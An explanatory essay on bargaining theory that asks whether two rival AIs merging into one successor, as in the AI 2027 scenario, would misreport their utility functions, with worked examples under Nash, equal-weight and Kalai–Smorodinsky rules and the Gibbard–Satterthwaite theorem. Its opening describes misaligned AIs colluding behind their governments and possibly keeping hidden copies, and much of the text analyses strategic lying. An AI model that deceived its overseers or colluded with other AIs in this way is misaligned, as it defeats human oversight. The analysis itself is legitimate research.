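# Incentives to misreport values when rival AIs negotiate a merged utility function

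## What merging utility functions means, and why honest reports matter

Two AI systems with conflicting goals could end the conflict by jointly building a successor that pursues a mixture of both goals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes one such merger. In its "race" ending, the American system Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers never intended. In 2029 the two governments, each with a vast new arsenal, accept the AIs' proposal to replace both systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs will design together. The governments expect a system devoted to the flourishing of both countries, but Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs, which wanted to avoid having to fight each other.

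The story describes a way to enforce the deal but not how the AIs weighed their two sets of goals. Each AI presumably knows its own goals better than its rival does, and what it says about them will shape the successor. Would either side misstate its goals to get more out of the compromise?

### Writing goals down as numbers

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate this with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. In their example, a person likes bananas best, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere between, and the scale sets a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. The person can have either a strawberry for certain or a gamble that yields a banana with probability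 s and a coconut otherwise. The utility of a strawberry is the value of s at which the person doesn't mind which they get. It is 0.5 if a strawberry is as good to them as an even chance of a banana, and 0.1 if it is only as good as a one-in-ten chance.

Other endpoints would have produced other numbers. Nash (1950) states in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for an agent, then so is au + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in their zero and the size of a degree but describe the same temperatures.

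So saying that an AI values an outcome at 70 means nothing until the zero and the unit of its scale are known. Two agents also have no common scale, because an agent's choices show how it ranks gambles but not whether it cares more than another agent does. If an AI claims to care about its goals ten times as much as its rival does, that isn't a lie within this theory, because no choice the AI could make would confirm or refute it. But the AI can lie about its relative preferences, such as how much of one thing it would risk to get another.

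Real AI systems may not have a well-defined utility function to report. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 serves an earlier system, Agent-4, which has many conflicting drives and has not worked out how to reconcile them. An AI in that position would struggle to state a utility function even if it tried. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) starts from the related problem that people, and language models acting for them, may know clearly what deal they want but still find it hard to put a number on an arbitrary outcome. Most bargaining theory needs those numbers, so the simplest case for studying honesty is an agent that knows its utility function and has to decide whether to report it truthfully.

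### The merged utility function

Two AIs, A and B, have utility functions U1 and U2. If they make no deal, they fight or stay separate, and their payoffs from doing so are the disagreement point. Some deals beat this point but are still wasteful. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for the other, and the efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier. Two capable negotiators should want a deal on the frontier, since with any other deal, at least one of them could do better without the other doing worse.

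When A and B hold the same beliefs about the world, a successor that reaches the frontier pursues a weighted sum of their utility functions:

U = wU1 + (1 − w)U2

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is A's weight. The result goes back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), in which Harsanyi sought a foundation for utilitarian ethics.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove it with little more than coin tosses. Put each party's utility at 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst. Put the successor's at 1 when both parties get their best and 0 when both get their worst. Suppose the successor can give A something that A values at a, and B something that B values at b. It could toss a coin in either of two ways:

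- Heads, both parties get those things; tails, both get their worst.
- Heads, A gets its thing and B its worst; tails, B gets its thing and A its worst.

A faces the same odds with either coin, and so does B, so both are indifferent between the coins. A successor that respects their preferences must be indifferent too. So satisfying both parties is worth as much to the successor as satisfying A alone plus satisfying B alone. Let w be the successor's value for A getting its best outcome while B gets its worst. A is indifferent between what it gets and a chance a of its best outcome, so the successor must value what A gets, on its own, at a times w. The same reasoning gives b times some weight for B, and the two weights add up to 1 because the successor values both parties getting their best outcomes at 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend the argument to larger groups and to scales with no top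 or bottom.

The same result has a geometric form. Plot each available deal as a point, with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. Since the parties can always agree to a lottery between two deals, the set of points has no dents. For a given w, all deals with the same U lie on a straight line, and maximizing U means sliding that line outward as far as it can go while still touching the set. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which studies machines that act for several owners, proves that every efficient policy lies at such a point of contact for some w. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that if agents pursue a compromise separately, each with its own resources, the outcome is inefficient when the frontier is smooth and they use different weights. To avoid this, they all have to maximize the same sum, which a single successor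 does automatically.

When the frontier is straight, the successor can rate every point on it equally. Suppose A and B are dividing one resource, and each values its share in proportion to its size, with the whole worth 1. The successor gives everything to A if w is above one half and everything to B if w is below it. At exactly one half it is indifferent among all splits, so no weight singles out a 60–40 split. To get that split, the parties have to add a tie-break to the successor's instructions or hold a lottery beforehand over which merged utility function it will receive. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of a successor that favors A and a 40 percent chance of one that favors B is worth as much to each party, on average, as the 60–40 split.

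The condition about shared beliefs matters because the coin argument works only if both parties agree on the odds. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot give both of them more than 20. But a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green offers each of them 0.9 × 30 = 27, by their own estimates. The efficient policy amounts to a bet, and Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift over time toward the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. A party might therefore misreport its beliefs too. If A and B agree about the facts, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's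 formula holds.

### Picking a point on the frontier

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weight w. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, recalls a long-standing criticism that the weight also cannot be separated from the scale of the utility function. If A's utility function is multiplied by two and w stays the same, the successor favors A more than before. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

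One possible fix is to rescale the two utility functions to a standard spread before adding them, but Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than no deal at all. In his two-party example, each party has two possible actions, and both end up at 0 without a compromise. After both utility functions are scaled by their variance, the outcome with the largest sum gives one party 3 and the other −1. The second party would refuse to sign, seemingly with good reason.

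Nash's approach avoids this by starting from the disagreement point. If the parties get d1 and d2 without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome, among those that leave neither party worse off, with the largest product of gains:

(U1 − d1) × (U2 − d2)

Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the values Nash assigns, Bill should hand over everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack gave up the hat as well, the gains would be 14 and 3, with a product of 42. If Bill instead kept the ball, they would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. Multiplying all of Bill's values by ten would multiply each product by ten, and the same trade would still have the largest, so the rule doesn't require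 Bill's and Jack's values to be on a common scale.

Nash derived the formula from conditions on a reasonable bargain. The bargain should waste nothing, treat the parties alike when their positions are mirror images, and stay the same if deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway are removed. The proof rescales both utility functions so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a deal with the deal at (1, 1) would push the product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetric square on or below the line where the gains sum to 2. If every deal in that square were available, efficiency and equal treatment would select (1, 1). Removing the deals that are not actually available doesn't change that choice, because (1, 1) is still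 available.

The proof also shows that Nash's deal maximizes a merged utility function, which in the original units is a weighted sum with each party's weight inversely proportional to its gain. The parties can thus agree on an outcome first and then calculate w from it, with a tie-break if the frontier is straight at that point. A model cited by Treutlein gives some reason to expect real bargaining to end near Nash's deal. In the model, the parties take turns making offers, and each round carries some risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's.

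Nash could leave honesty aside because he assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other." Without that assumption, someone has to report each bargainer's utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that the bargaining approach selects among alternatives solely by their utilities, so the calculation treats a false utility function exactly like a true one. Because the rule ignores units, an agent can't change the outcome by multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number. But an agent can still distort the relative sizes of the differences between its utilities, and *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* warns that the solution can then favor one agent disproportionately.

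### Agreement, enforcement and knowledge

A and B might fail to agree on weights. They might agree and then cheat, for example by keeping hidden copies of themselves running after the handover. Or they might agree, keep every promise, and still build the wrong successor because one side misreported what it wanted.

*AI 2027 Response*, a reply to the scenario, has reservations about the merger, but they are more about enforcing and executing the deal than about the incentive to cooperate. Even perfect enforcement would not protect against a false report, because the successor would pursue the function in the contract even if A had lied about U1. Agreeing on weights depends more on honesty, since any method for setting them uses reported values. Still, two AIs could readily accept Nash's rule and have every reason to mistrust the figures that go into it. The question about Consensus-1 concerns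 those figures.

Private information is what one party knows about its own values, beliefs or strength and the other does not. Treutlein distinguishes bargaining under complete information, where everyone knows everyone else's options and utility functions, from bargaining under incomplete information, where they don't. Rival AIs developed in separate, secretive projects seem to face incomplete information, at least until they can inspect each other.

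Economists have two standards for a rule that turns reports into an outcome. A rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each party whatever the others report. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to it can do no better than bid that amount, whatever it believes about its rivals. A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is best on average, provided that the others are honest too. Under a rule that meets only this weaker standard, A's honesty depends on A expecting B to be honest and having roughly the beliefs about B's possible values that the designer assumed. If A suspects that B is shading its report, or A has stolen a copy of B's report, the guarantee may no longer hold. It would be unwise to rule out either possibility when the parties are competing AIs with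 strong hacking skills.

### Two resources, two AIs

A small example makes the incentives concrete. A and B have to divide two resources, X and Y, and can split either of them in any proportion. They value the whole of each resource as follows:

| | All of X | All of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 40 |

A share of a resource is worth that share of the resource's full value. If A receives a share x of X and a share y of Y, and B receives the rest, then A's utility is 70x + 30y and B's is 60(1 − x) + 40(1 − y). Without a deal, each side's utility is 0. Each side's values add up to 100 only for convenience, and B's could just as well be 6 and 4.

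Both AIs prefer X to Y, so they compete for it, but A's preference is stronger, which leaves room for trade. Splitting both resources evenly gives each AI 50. If A then trades its half of Y for another quarter of X, A rises to 52.5 and B to 55. Such trades remain possible as long as A holds some Y and B holds some X. The frontier therefore consists of two straight segments. One runs from B taking everything (0 for A, 100 for B) to A taking X and B taking Y (70 and 40), and the other runs from there to A taking everything (100 and 0). Any deal on the frontier between these corners splits one of the resources, and a weight alone does not determine the split.

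Suppose both AIs know how much X and Y there is and that no deal means 0 for each. The only private information is how each side values X against Y. Nash's rule ignores the unit of each scale, so a single ratio describes each side's values, 70 to 30 for A and 60 to 40 for B. Each AI reports its ratio, and the rule returns a division. Neither AI can check the other's ratio.

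## List what each side can misreport and compute what it gains

The two AIs dividing X and Y each report a single ratio, but a real merger would ask them for more. Whoever designs the successor needs to know how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another, how it feels about gambles, what it would get if the talks failed, what it expects to happen, and which things it wants at all. A party can shade any of these, and the direction that pays depends on the rule that turns reports into a deal. These are the usual directions:

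| What a party reports | Which way it gains by shading |
|---|---|
| Relative intensities | Toward the contested resource under equal weights; toward the rival's own values under Nash's rule |
| Attitude to risk | Bolder than it is, unless the deal itself could leave it worse off than no deal |
| Disagreement payoff | Up |
| Interest in particular things | Attached to what it will give up, indifferent to what it will receive |
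| Beliefs | Varies; sometimes toward the rival's beliefs |

The outcome under Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units of utility, so a party gains nothing by multiplying its whole utility function by ten. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows that not every rule has this property. In the survey's running example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. The candidate's payoff is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Nash's rule sets t at one half, even if the Union doubles its reported payoffs. With the doubled report, a rule that equalizes the two sides' raw gains would raise t to two thirds, which hurts the Union, so under that rule a party should understate its scale. A rule that adds up raw payoffs would instead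 set t at 0, giving the Union everything.

### Exaggeration under equal weights

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) first rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that giving them equal weights is meaningful. In the example, each AI values getting nothing at 0 and getting everything at 100, so the values only need dividing by 100 to fit this scale.

If both AIs are honest, the successor gives X to A, which values it at 70 to B's 60, and Y to B, which values it at 40 to A's 30. A ends up with 70 and B with 40. But B would rather have X, and it can get it by claiming to value X at 75 and Y at 25. The successor then gives X to B and Y to A. By their true values, B now has 60 and A has 30, so B has gained 20 and A has lost 40. The outcome is also inefficient, because A could get the same 30 from three sevenths of X, leaving B with the rest of X and all of Y, worth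 74.3.

B can tell this lie without knowing anything about A. Each side's values add up to 100, so the side that claims more for X must claim less for Y, and each AI gets exactly one resource unless the reports tie. Since B prefers X, no report serves it better than claiming 100 for X and 0 for Y, whatever A reports. This holds if the reports are additive, meaning that they give each resource a value and add the values up.

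If B is honest, A gains nothing from a false additive report, because it already gets X and can't outbid B on both resources. But A may have to exaggerate in self-defense. If B claims 75/25, for example, A can win X back by claiming 76/24. The bidding ends when both claim 100/0. The successor is then indifferent among all divisions, and if it splits everything evenly, each AI gets 50. A gets 20 less than it would if both were honest, and B gets 10 more. Both would still do better if A traded some of its Y for some of B's X.

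### Disguise under Nash's rule

Nash's rule rewards a different lie. With honest reports, it gives all of Y to B and splits X. If A's share of X is x, the product of the two gains is

70x × (100 − 60x)

which is largest at x = 5/6. A gets 58.3 and B gets 50. Now suppose B claims a value b for X, still below A's 70, and 100 − b for Y. The second factor becomes 100 − bx, and the best x becomes 50/b, so A's share shrinks as B's claim rises. If B claims 69/31, A's share of X drops to 72.5 percent. A then has 50.7, and B, by its true values, has 56.5.

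B gains by reporting values nearly identical to A's. It still gets Y, and by understating how much it values Y, it gets more of X as compensation.

| Rule | B's report | A's true payoff | B's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60/40 (honest) | 70 | 40 |
| Equal weights | 75/25 | 30 | 60 |
| Nash | 60/40 (honest) | 58.3 | 50 |
| Nash | 69/31 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Nash | 71/29 | 50 | 42.9 |

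If B claims 71/29, it does worse than if it had told the truth. It now claims to want X more strongly than A does, so the roles reverse: A gets all of Y and two sevenths of X, and B gets the other five sevenths of X. The reversal barely affects A, which gets about 50 whether B's claim for X is just below or just above its own.

Against an honest B, A again can't profit from a false additive report. As long as A claims more than 60 for X, its claim multiplies every product by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If A claims less than 60, it gets Y and at most a sixth of X, worth at most 41.7 to it in total.

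So B's best lie is very close to its worst one, and B has to know A's ratio to tell them apart. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post about lying in bargaining, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, recalled a similar danger from work on cake-cutting, where a liar who misjudges the other players can end up worse off. Armstrong agreed that the liar needs to know both the other player's utility function and the set of options.

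B still gains by lying when it is unsure of A's values, but it may tell a smaller lie. Suppose B thinks that A's ratio is equally likely to be 70/30 or 65/35, and that A will report it truthfully. Claiming 69/31 gives B 56.5 in the first case and 46.2 in the second, an average of 51.3. Claiming 64/36 gives it 53.1 in both cases, and reporting truthfully gives it 50. B therefore claims 64/36, whereas it would claim 69/31 if it knew A's ratio was 70/30.

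### Hiding caution

A utility function also describes a party's attitude to risk. A risk-averse party prefers half of a resource for certain to a coin toss for all of it, so it assigns half the resource more than half the utility of the whole. Nash's rule gives such a party less of the resource than it would give a risk-neutral one.

Kıbrıs's tariff example shows how much a side can gain by hiding its risk aversion. Suppose the candidate country is risk-averse and its payoff is the square root of t, while the Union's is still 1 − t. With honest reports, Nash's rule sets the tariff at one third, which already gives the candidate 58 percent of its maximum utility. Moving to one half would raise the candidate's true utility by 22 percent but cut the Union's by 25 percent, lowering the product that the rule maximizes. If the candidate claims that its payoff is simply t, however, the rule sets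 the tariff at one half, and the candidate gets the 22 percent gain. When both sides are equally risk-averse, the tariff is one half whether both admit it or both hide it, but a side that admits it alone gets a smaller share.

Kıbrıs reports a 1981 proof by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under Nash's rule, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent if the opponent's preferences are otherwise the same. They found the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. So under either rule, a party bargaining over outcomes that involve no risk has an incentive to appear less risk-averse than it is.

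Risk aversion is usually a disadvantage in bargaining, but it can become an advantage when the agreement is itself a gamble that might leave a party worse off than if it had never agreed. Roth and Rothblum (1982) show this in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept such a gamble. Handing everything over to a newly built successor looks like a gamble of this kind, since the project could fail after both parties have given up their independence. If so, an AI might exaggerate its fear of a botched handover while playing down its caution about everything else, and a designer can't assume that it will always understate its risk aversion.

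### False fallbacks and feigned attachments

Nash's rule divides the gains over the disagreement point, so a party benefits from claiming that it would do well without a deal. If B claims that it would get 20 without a deal, instead of 0, and A believes this, A's share of X falls from five sixths to two thirds, and B gets 60 instead of 50.

B can also pretend to value something it has no use for. Suppose B alone controls a third resource, Z, which is worth nothing to B and 40 to A, and A can offer computing time, which both value equally, in exchange. Under Nash's rule, A gives computing time worth 20, halfway between Z's values to the two sides. If B claims to value Z at 20, A gives 30. If B claims more than 40, they don't trade, and B loses the 20 it could have gained by reporting honestly.

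On the other side of the trade, A would like to appear less interested than it is. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives the everyday example of a buyer who would pay a high price but acts indifferent to get a lower one. Rival AIs would have many chances to feign indifference or objection, because a merger covers everything either of them controls. Each could find some part of the other's plans that it doesn't mind and ask for a concession in return for allowing it.

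### Misreported beliefs

To shift weight toward the party that predicts better, the successor needs each party's predictions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the exact rule for the shift. The successor evaluates each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation.

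The example of Alice and Bob's cake, from Critch's work with Russell, shows how a party could exploit this. Both value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. Suppose their robot starts by giving them equal weights. If both are honest, the weights shift to 0.9 to 0.1, in Alice's favor if the cake is red and in Bob's if it is green. Whoever has the larger weight gets the whole cake, so each expects a value of 27.

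Now Alice claims to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, and Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, but splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the robot splits it. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs. Bob expects 18, which is less than the 20 he would get from cutting the cake in half.

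Alice gains by moving her stated beliefs toward Bob's, much as B gained by copying A's values. She would have won the red case by a wide margin, so she can give up some of that margin to do better in the green case. But if the robot has many decisions to make and Alice is right about the world, the lie reduces her influence over later decisions. Each red cake would multiply her weight relative to Bob's by nine if she had been honest, but by only five after the lie. A lie about beliefs therefore helps most when the decision that matters comes early.

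Critch notes that a party also has an incentive to misstate its beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect its utility. The theorem doesn't cover either lie, because it assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs. Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem and ranks it as harder than getting the machine to hit a particular point on the frontier.

### What unrestricted reports allow

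The gains in the X and Y example were modest because B could change only one ratio. Most utility functions over possible futures are more complex, and a party can gain more when it has more freedom in what it reports.

Armstrong's post proves that no rule can always select an efficient outcome, treat the players alike when their positions are mirror images, and never reward a lie. The proof assumes that such a rule exists and uses two small cases to reach a contradiction.

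In the first case, five outcomes are worth (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55) to Alice and Bob respectively. The list is symmetric, so the rule selects (0.95, 0.95). Bob then claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to him. The reported frontier runs from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and then to (1, 0). Any lottery along the first stretch mixes an outcome that Bob values at 1 with one that he actually values at 0.95, so he would gain from the lie. If lying never benefits anyone, the rule must select a point on the second stretch, between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0).

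In the second case, the outcomes are worth (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the rule selects (0.55, 0.55). This time Alice lies, claiming 0.6 for the outcome worth 0.4 to her and 0.95 for the one worth 0.6. The reported list is now identical to the one Bob's lie produced, so the rule has to select from the same stretch as before. Everything on that stretch is really worth at least 0.6 to Alice, more than the 0.55 she would get by being honest. So one of the two lies must benefit the one who tells it.

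The proof doesn't show how much a liar can gain, but the comments under *In the Pareto world liars prosper* include a worked example. If Bob lies and the rule then selects the point where both reported utilities are equal, his true payoff rises from 0.95 to about 0.97 and Alice's falls from 0.95 to about 0.61. A selfish negotiator would tell this lie even though Alice loses far more than Bob gains.

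*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) argues that the problem can be far worse, because a liar who knows an honest partner's utility function can make Nash's rule select any outcome that both of them really prefer to no deal. With X and Y, for example, B could pick the division that gives A 2 percent of X and B everything else, which is worth 1.4 to A and 98.8 to B. B then reports that every other division would be worse for it than no deal. Nash's rule only considers deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, so B's chosen division is the only one left.

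With lotteries, the rule could still combine B's division with a small chance that A gets everything. B prevents this by claiming that the other divisions are much worse than no deal. In this example, the claimed loss has to be about 70 times the gain B claims from its chosen division. Armstrong sums up the honest party's position as "gain epsilon more than the default point, while thinking you got a good deal."

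The same reasoning applies to any rule that depends only on the reported utilities and the disagreement point. If A would have reached some outcome with some honest partner, B can get that outcome by reporting that partner's utility function. The rule only determines which outcomes a well-informed liar can choose from. B can gain by lying unless the truth already gets it the best of these outcomes, as it does when a coin toss decides which party gets its way.

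The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is designed to be fair, but it is no safer. With additive reports, A and B get 53.8 each if both are honest, and B can raise its payoff to 56.8 by claiming 69/31. With unrestricted reports, Armstrong finds that this rule also lets the liar choose the outcome. The liar has to keep the reported value of its best possible outcome high, since the rule measures each party's gains against that value. It can do so by claiming to prize something that the other party hates and will never agree to. A comment under *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* suggests an easier trick, which is to pretend that unachievable outcomes are no better than the best achievable one. Suppose that B secretly values some unreachable outcome at 1,000. If B reports this, getting all of X counts as only 6 percent of its maximum. If B claims that nothing is better than getting all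 of X and Y, getting all of X counts as 60 percent.

The extreme lie works because B claims that most deals are worse for it than no deal. Gómez proves a result, first noticed by the economist Joel Sobel, for reports that run from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything and always treat more as better. If the parties can also use lotteries, Nash's rule gives each of them at least half of its reported maximum. If A had less than half, adding a small chance of A getting everything would raise A's utility by a larger percentage than it lowered B's, so the product of their utilities would rise. An honest A therefore gets at least 50 out of 100, however B lies within that format. Under the extreme lie, A gets only 1.4, because B has reported that letting A have everything would be a catastrophe.

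A merger contract could limit the damage by disallowing any report that ranks a deal below no deal. That might be reasonable for dividing resources, but a successor could do things that one party honestly considers worse than fighting. The contract would then exclude the preferences that party most needs to express.

### When both sides lie

Armstrong expects that if both AIs use the extreme lie, they will usually end up at the disagreement point. If each rejects every deal except one that gives it nearly all of X and Y, no deal is acceptable to both. The exception is when the same outcome is best for both AIs.

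This describes two parties who have each prepared a lie for an honest opponent. The argument is less convincing if each can foresee the other's report. If A knows that B will reject everything except the division that leaves A with 1.4, A does better to accept 1.4 than to insist on its own terms and get nothing. So two extreme lies are not an equilibrium (a pair of reports that are each the best reply to the other), as long as each lie leaves the other party something. The party that commits first has the advantage, so both AIs would rush to make commitments they cannot take back, which may be worse for a peaceful merger than the collapse itself.

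Economists have mostly studied cases where the allowed lies are limited, and their results are less bleak. In the simplest case, two parties divide a single good under Nash's rule, and neither may claim to enjoy risk. Crawford and Varian (1979) found in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that each party does best to claim that it is indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports. The good is then split evenly. The lies waste nothing, but they erase any advantage the less cautious party would have had if both were honest.

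Gómez drops the limit and lets parties claim to enjoy risk, so there is no longer a single predicted outcome. In an example with the same true payoffs as the risk-averse tariff negotiation, the more cautious party gets a third with honest reports and half when neither side may claim to enjoy risk. Without that limit, it can get any share from a quarter to a half in equilibrium, and a party that can credibly commit to its report first chooses which. In other equilibria, the two sides' claims are too greedy to be compatible, and in Gómez's model a coin toss then decides who gets everything.

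With several goods, the parties can also lie about which good they prefer. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) shows that the equilibria of this lying game include every division that a certain market could produce given the parties' true values. In that market, each party starts with half of every good, and they trade at fixed prices until neither wants to trade more. The result holds under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and Sobel's later *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* extends it to the equal-weights rule.

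*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) adds that when two parties submit additive reports, these market divisions are the only equilibria, and both parties report the same ratio. Identical reports make many divisions equally good, so in this model each party's report also includes a proposed division. The average of the proposals breaks the tie if the rule allows it.

For A and B, the shared ratio can be anywhere from 60/40 to 70/30. If both claim 65/35, A gets 77 percent of X, B gets the rest of X and all of Y, and each ends up with 53.8. Neither can improve on this by changing its own claim. If B claims less than 65 for X, for example, it gets a smaller share of X, and if it claims more, the roles reverse and it drops to 46.2. Across all these equilibria, A gets between 50 and 58.3, B gets between 50 and 57.1, and the outcome is efficient. Both AIs are lying, except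 at the ends of the range, but neither does worse than it would from an even split of everything.

That is much better than Armstrong's collapse, but it requires the AIs to settle on the same false ratio, and each prefers a different one. A does best if both report B's true values, and B does best if both report A's. Suppose each aims for its preferred ratio, so A claims 61/39 and B claims 69/31. B then appears to want X more than A does, so most of X goes to B and all of Y goes to A. By their true values, A gets 42.6 and B gets 49.2, which is less than each would have got if both had told the truth.

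## Check whether any rule makes honesty the best policy

A party can sometimes gain by lying under equal weights, Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Armstrong proved that this is true of every rule that is efficient and treats the parties alike, so a designer who wants honest reports has to give up at least one of those properties. Between 1973 and 1980, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economists Mark Satterthwaite and Aanund Hylland identified the few strategyproof rules that remain.

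### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that don't use chance. Each voter ranks the possible outcomes in any order, and the rule turns the rankings into a single outcome. As Gibbard (1977) states in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, any such rule that can produce three or more outcomes is either manipulable or dictatorial. A manipulable rule is one that isn't strategyproof, meaning that a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Under a dictatorial rule, one voter always gets its favorite among the outcomes the rule can produce.

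The proof is short for two parties and three outcomes. Suppose A and B must choose among three successor designs, P, Q and R, using a strategyproof rule that can produce each of them.

Suppose the rule picks P, and A then submits a new ranking in which everything that was below P is still below it. If honesty is the best policy, the rule must still pick P. If it switched to Q, either A originally ranked Q above P and gained by submitting the new ranking, or Q is below P in both rankings and an AI that truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

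It follows that if both AIs rank P first, the rule picks P. Some pair of rankings produces P, and moving P to the top of both can't change that. The rule also never picks Q when both AIs rank P above Q. If it did, it would still pick Q after both AIs moved P to first place and Q to second, but the rule picks P whenever both rank P first.

Now suppose the AIs disagree, with A ranking the designs P, Q, R and B ranking them Q, P, R. The rule must pick P or Q, since both AIs prefer either one to R. If it picks P, B might try to block P by submitting Q, R, P. The rule can't then pick Q, because B would gain by lying, and it can't pick R, because both AIs rank Q above R. So it still picks P, even though B now ranks P last. Any other ranking from B could only move P up, and A can reorder the designs below P without affecting the result. A therefore gets P whenever A ranks it first.

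A's control then spreads to the other designs. Suppose A ranks them R, P, Q and B ranks them Q, R, P. The rule can't pick Q, because A prefers P and could get it by claiming to like P best. It can't pick P, because both AIs prefer R. So it picks R, and it would still pick R if A swapped P and Q in its ranking. That swap recreates the first disagreement with R in place of P, so the same steps give A control of R, and a similar argument gives it control of Q. If the rule had picked Q in the first disagreement, B would have become the dictator instead.

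### Adding lotteries and intensities

Merging AIs can report how strongly they prefer one outcome to another and can put a lottery in the contract, but the theorem covers neither option.

Gibbard's 1977 paper considers voting rules that use chance. Voters still submit rankings, but the rule assigns a probability to each outcome, and an honest ranking must give each voter the highest expected utility it can get, however strong its preferences are. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, passes this test. So does a rule that draws two outcomes at random and lets the voters choose between them by majority.

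Gibbard calls these examples unattractive and proves that every other strategyproof rule is much like them. Each is a lottery over two kinds of rules, those that only one voter can influence and those that can produce only two outcomes, fixed in advance. If there are at least three outcomes, and the rule must never pick one when everybody ranks some other outcome above it, only lotteries over dictators remain. If the lottery has to be efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for everyone, the rule has to be a plain dictatorship. The main theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent between outcomes. Allowing ties adds a few rules, such as one where a second voter chooses among the dictator's tied favorites, but these follow the same pattern whenever nobody is indifferent.

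Hylland's unpublished 1980 paper lets the parties report full utility functions. It shows that a rule is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship whose odds don't depend on the reports, so the rule can't use the intensities the parties report. The result assumes that there are at least three outcomes, that each party has a single favorite but may otherwise have any utility function, and that the rule is certain to pick an outcome that is everyone's favorite. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2006) sets out these conditions and gives a newer proof.

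For two parties, the argument begins with a case where A's favorite is P, B's favorite is Q, and B values P almost as much as Q but R much less. B could get P for certain by claiming it as its favorite too. To keep B honest, the rule must give B nearly as much value as P would, so it can put almost no probability on R. The rest is split between P and Q. This split can't depend on how A values the other outcomes, since otherwise A would report whatever values gave P the best chance. Dutta and colleagues show that the same split must apply to every pair of favorites. For example, the split might give A's favorite 60 percent and B's favorite 40 percent.

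Suppose R is a compromise that both AIs value almost as much as their favorites. An AI whose true favorite is R, with P a close second and Q worthless, would get R 60 percent of the time by being honest. If A's report gave P and R a combined chance above 60 percent, that AI would copy A's report. So P and R together get at most 60 percent and, by the same reasoning on B's side, Q and R together get at most 40. Adding these limits, the chances of P and Q plus twice the chance of R come to at most 100 percent. Since the chances of P, Q and R already total 100 percent, R's chance must be zero. It must also be zero when the AIs like R less, because raising the reported value of an outcome never lowers its chance under a strategyproof rule.

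Dutta and colleagues give the example of a thousand voters who each have a different favorite but all agree on the second-best outcome. Random dictatorship never picks that outcome, which is a serious defect in a rule for compromise.

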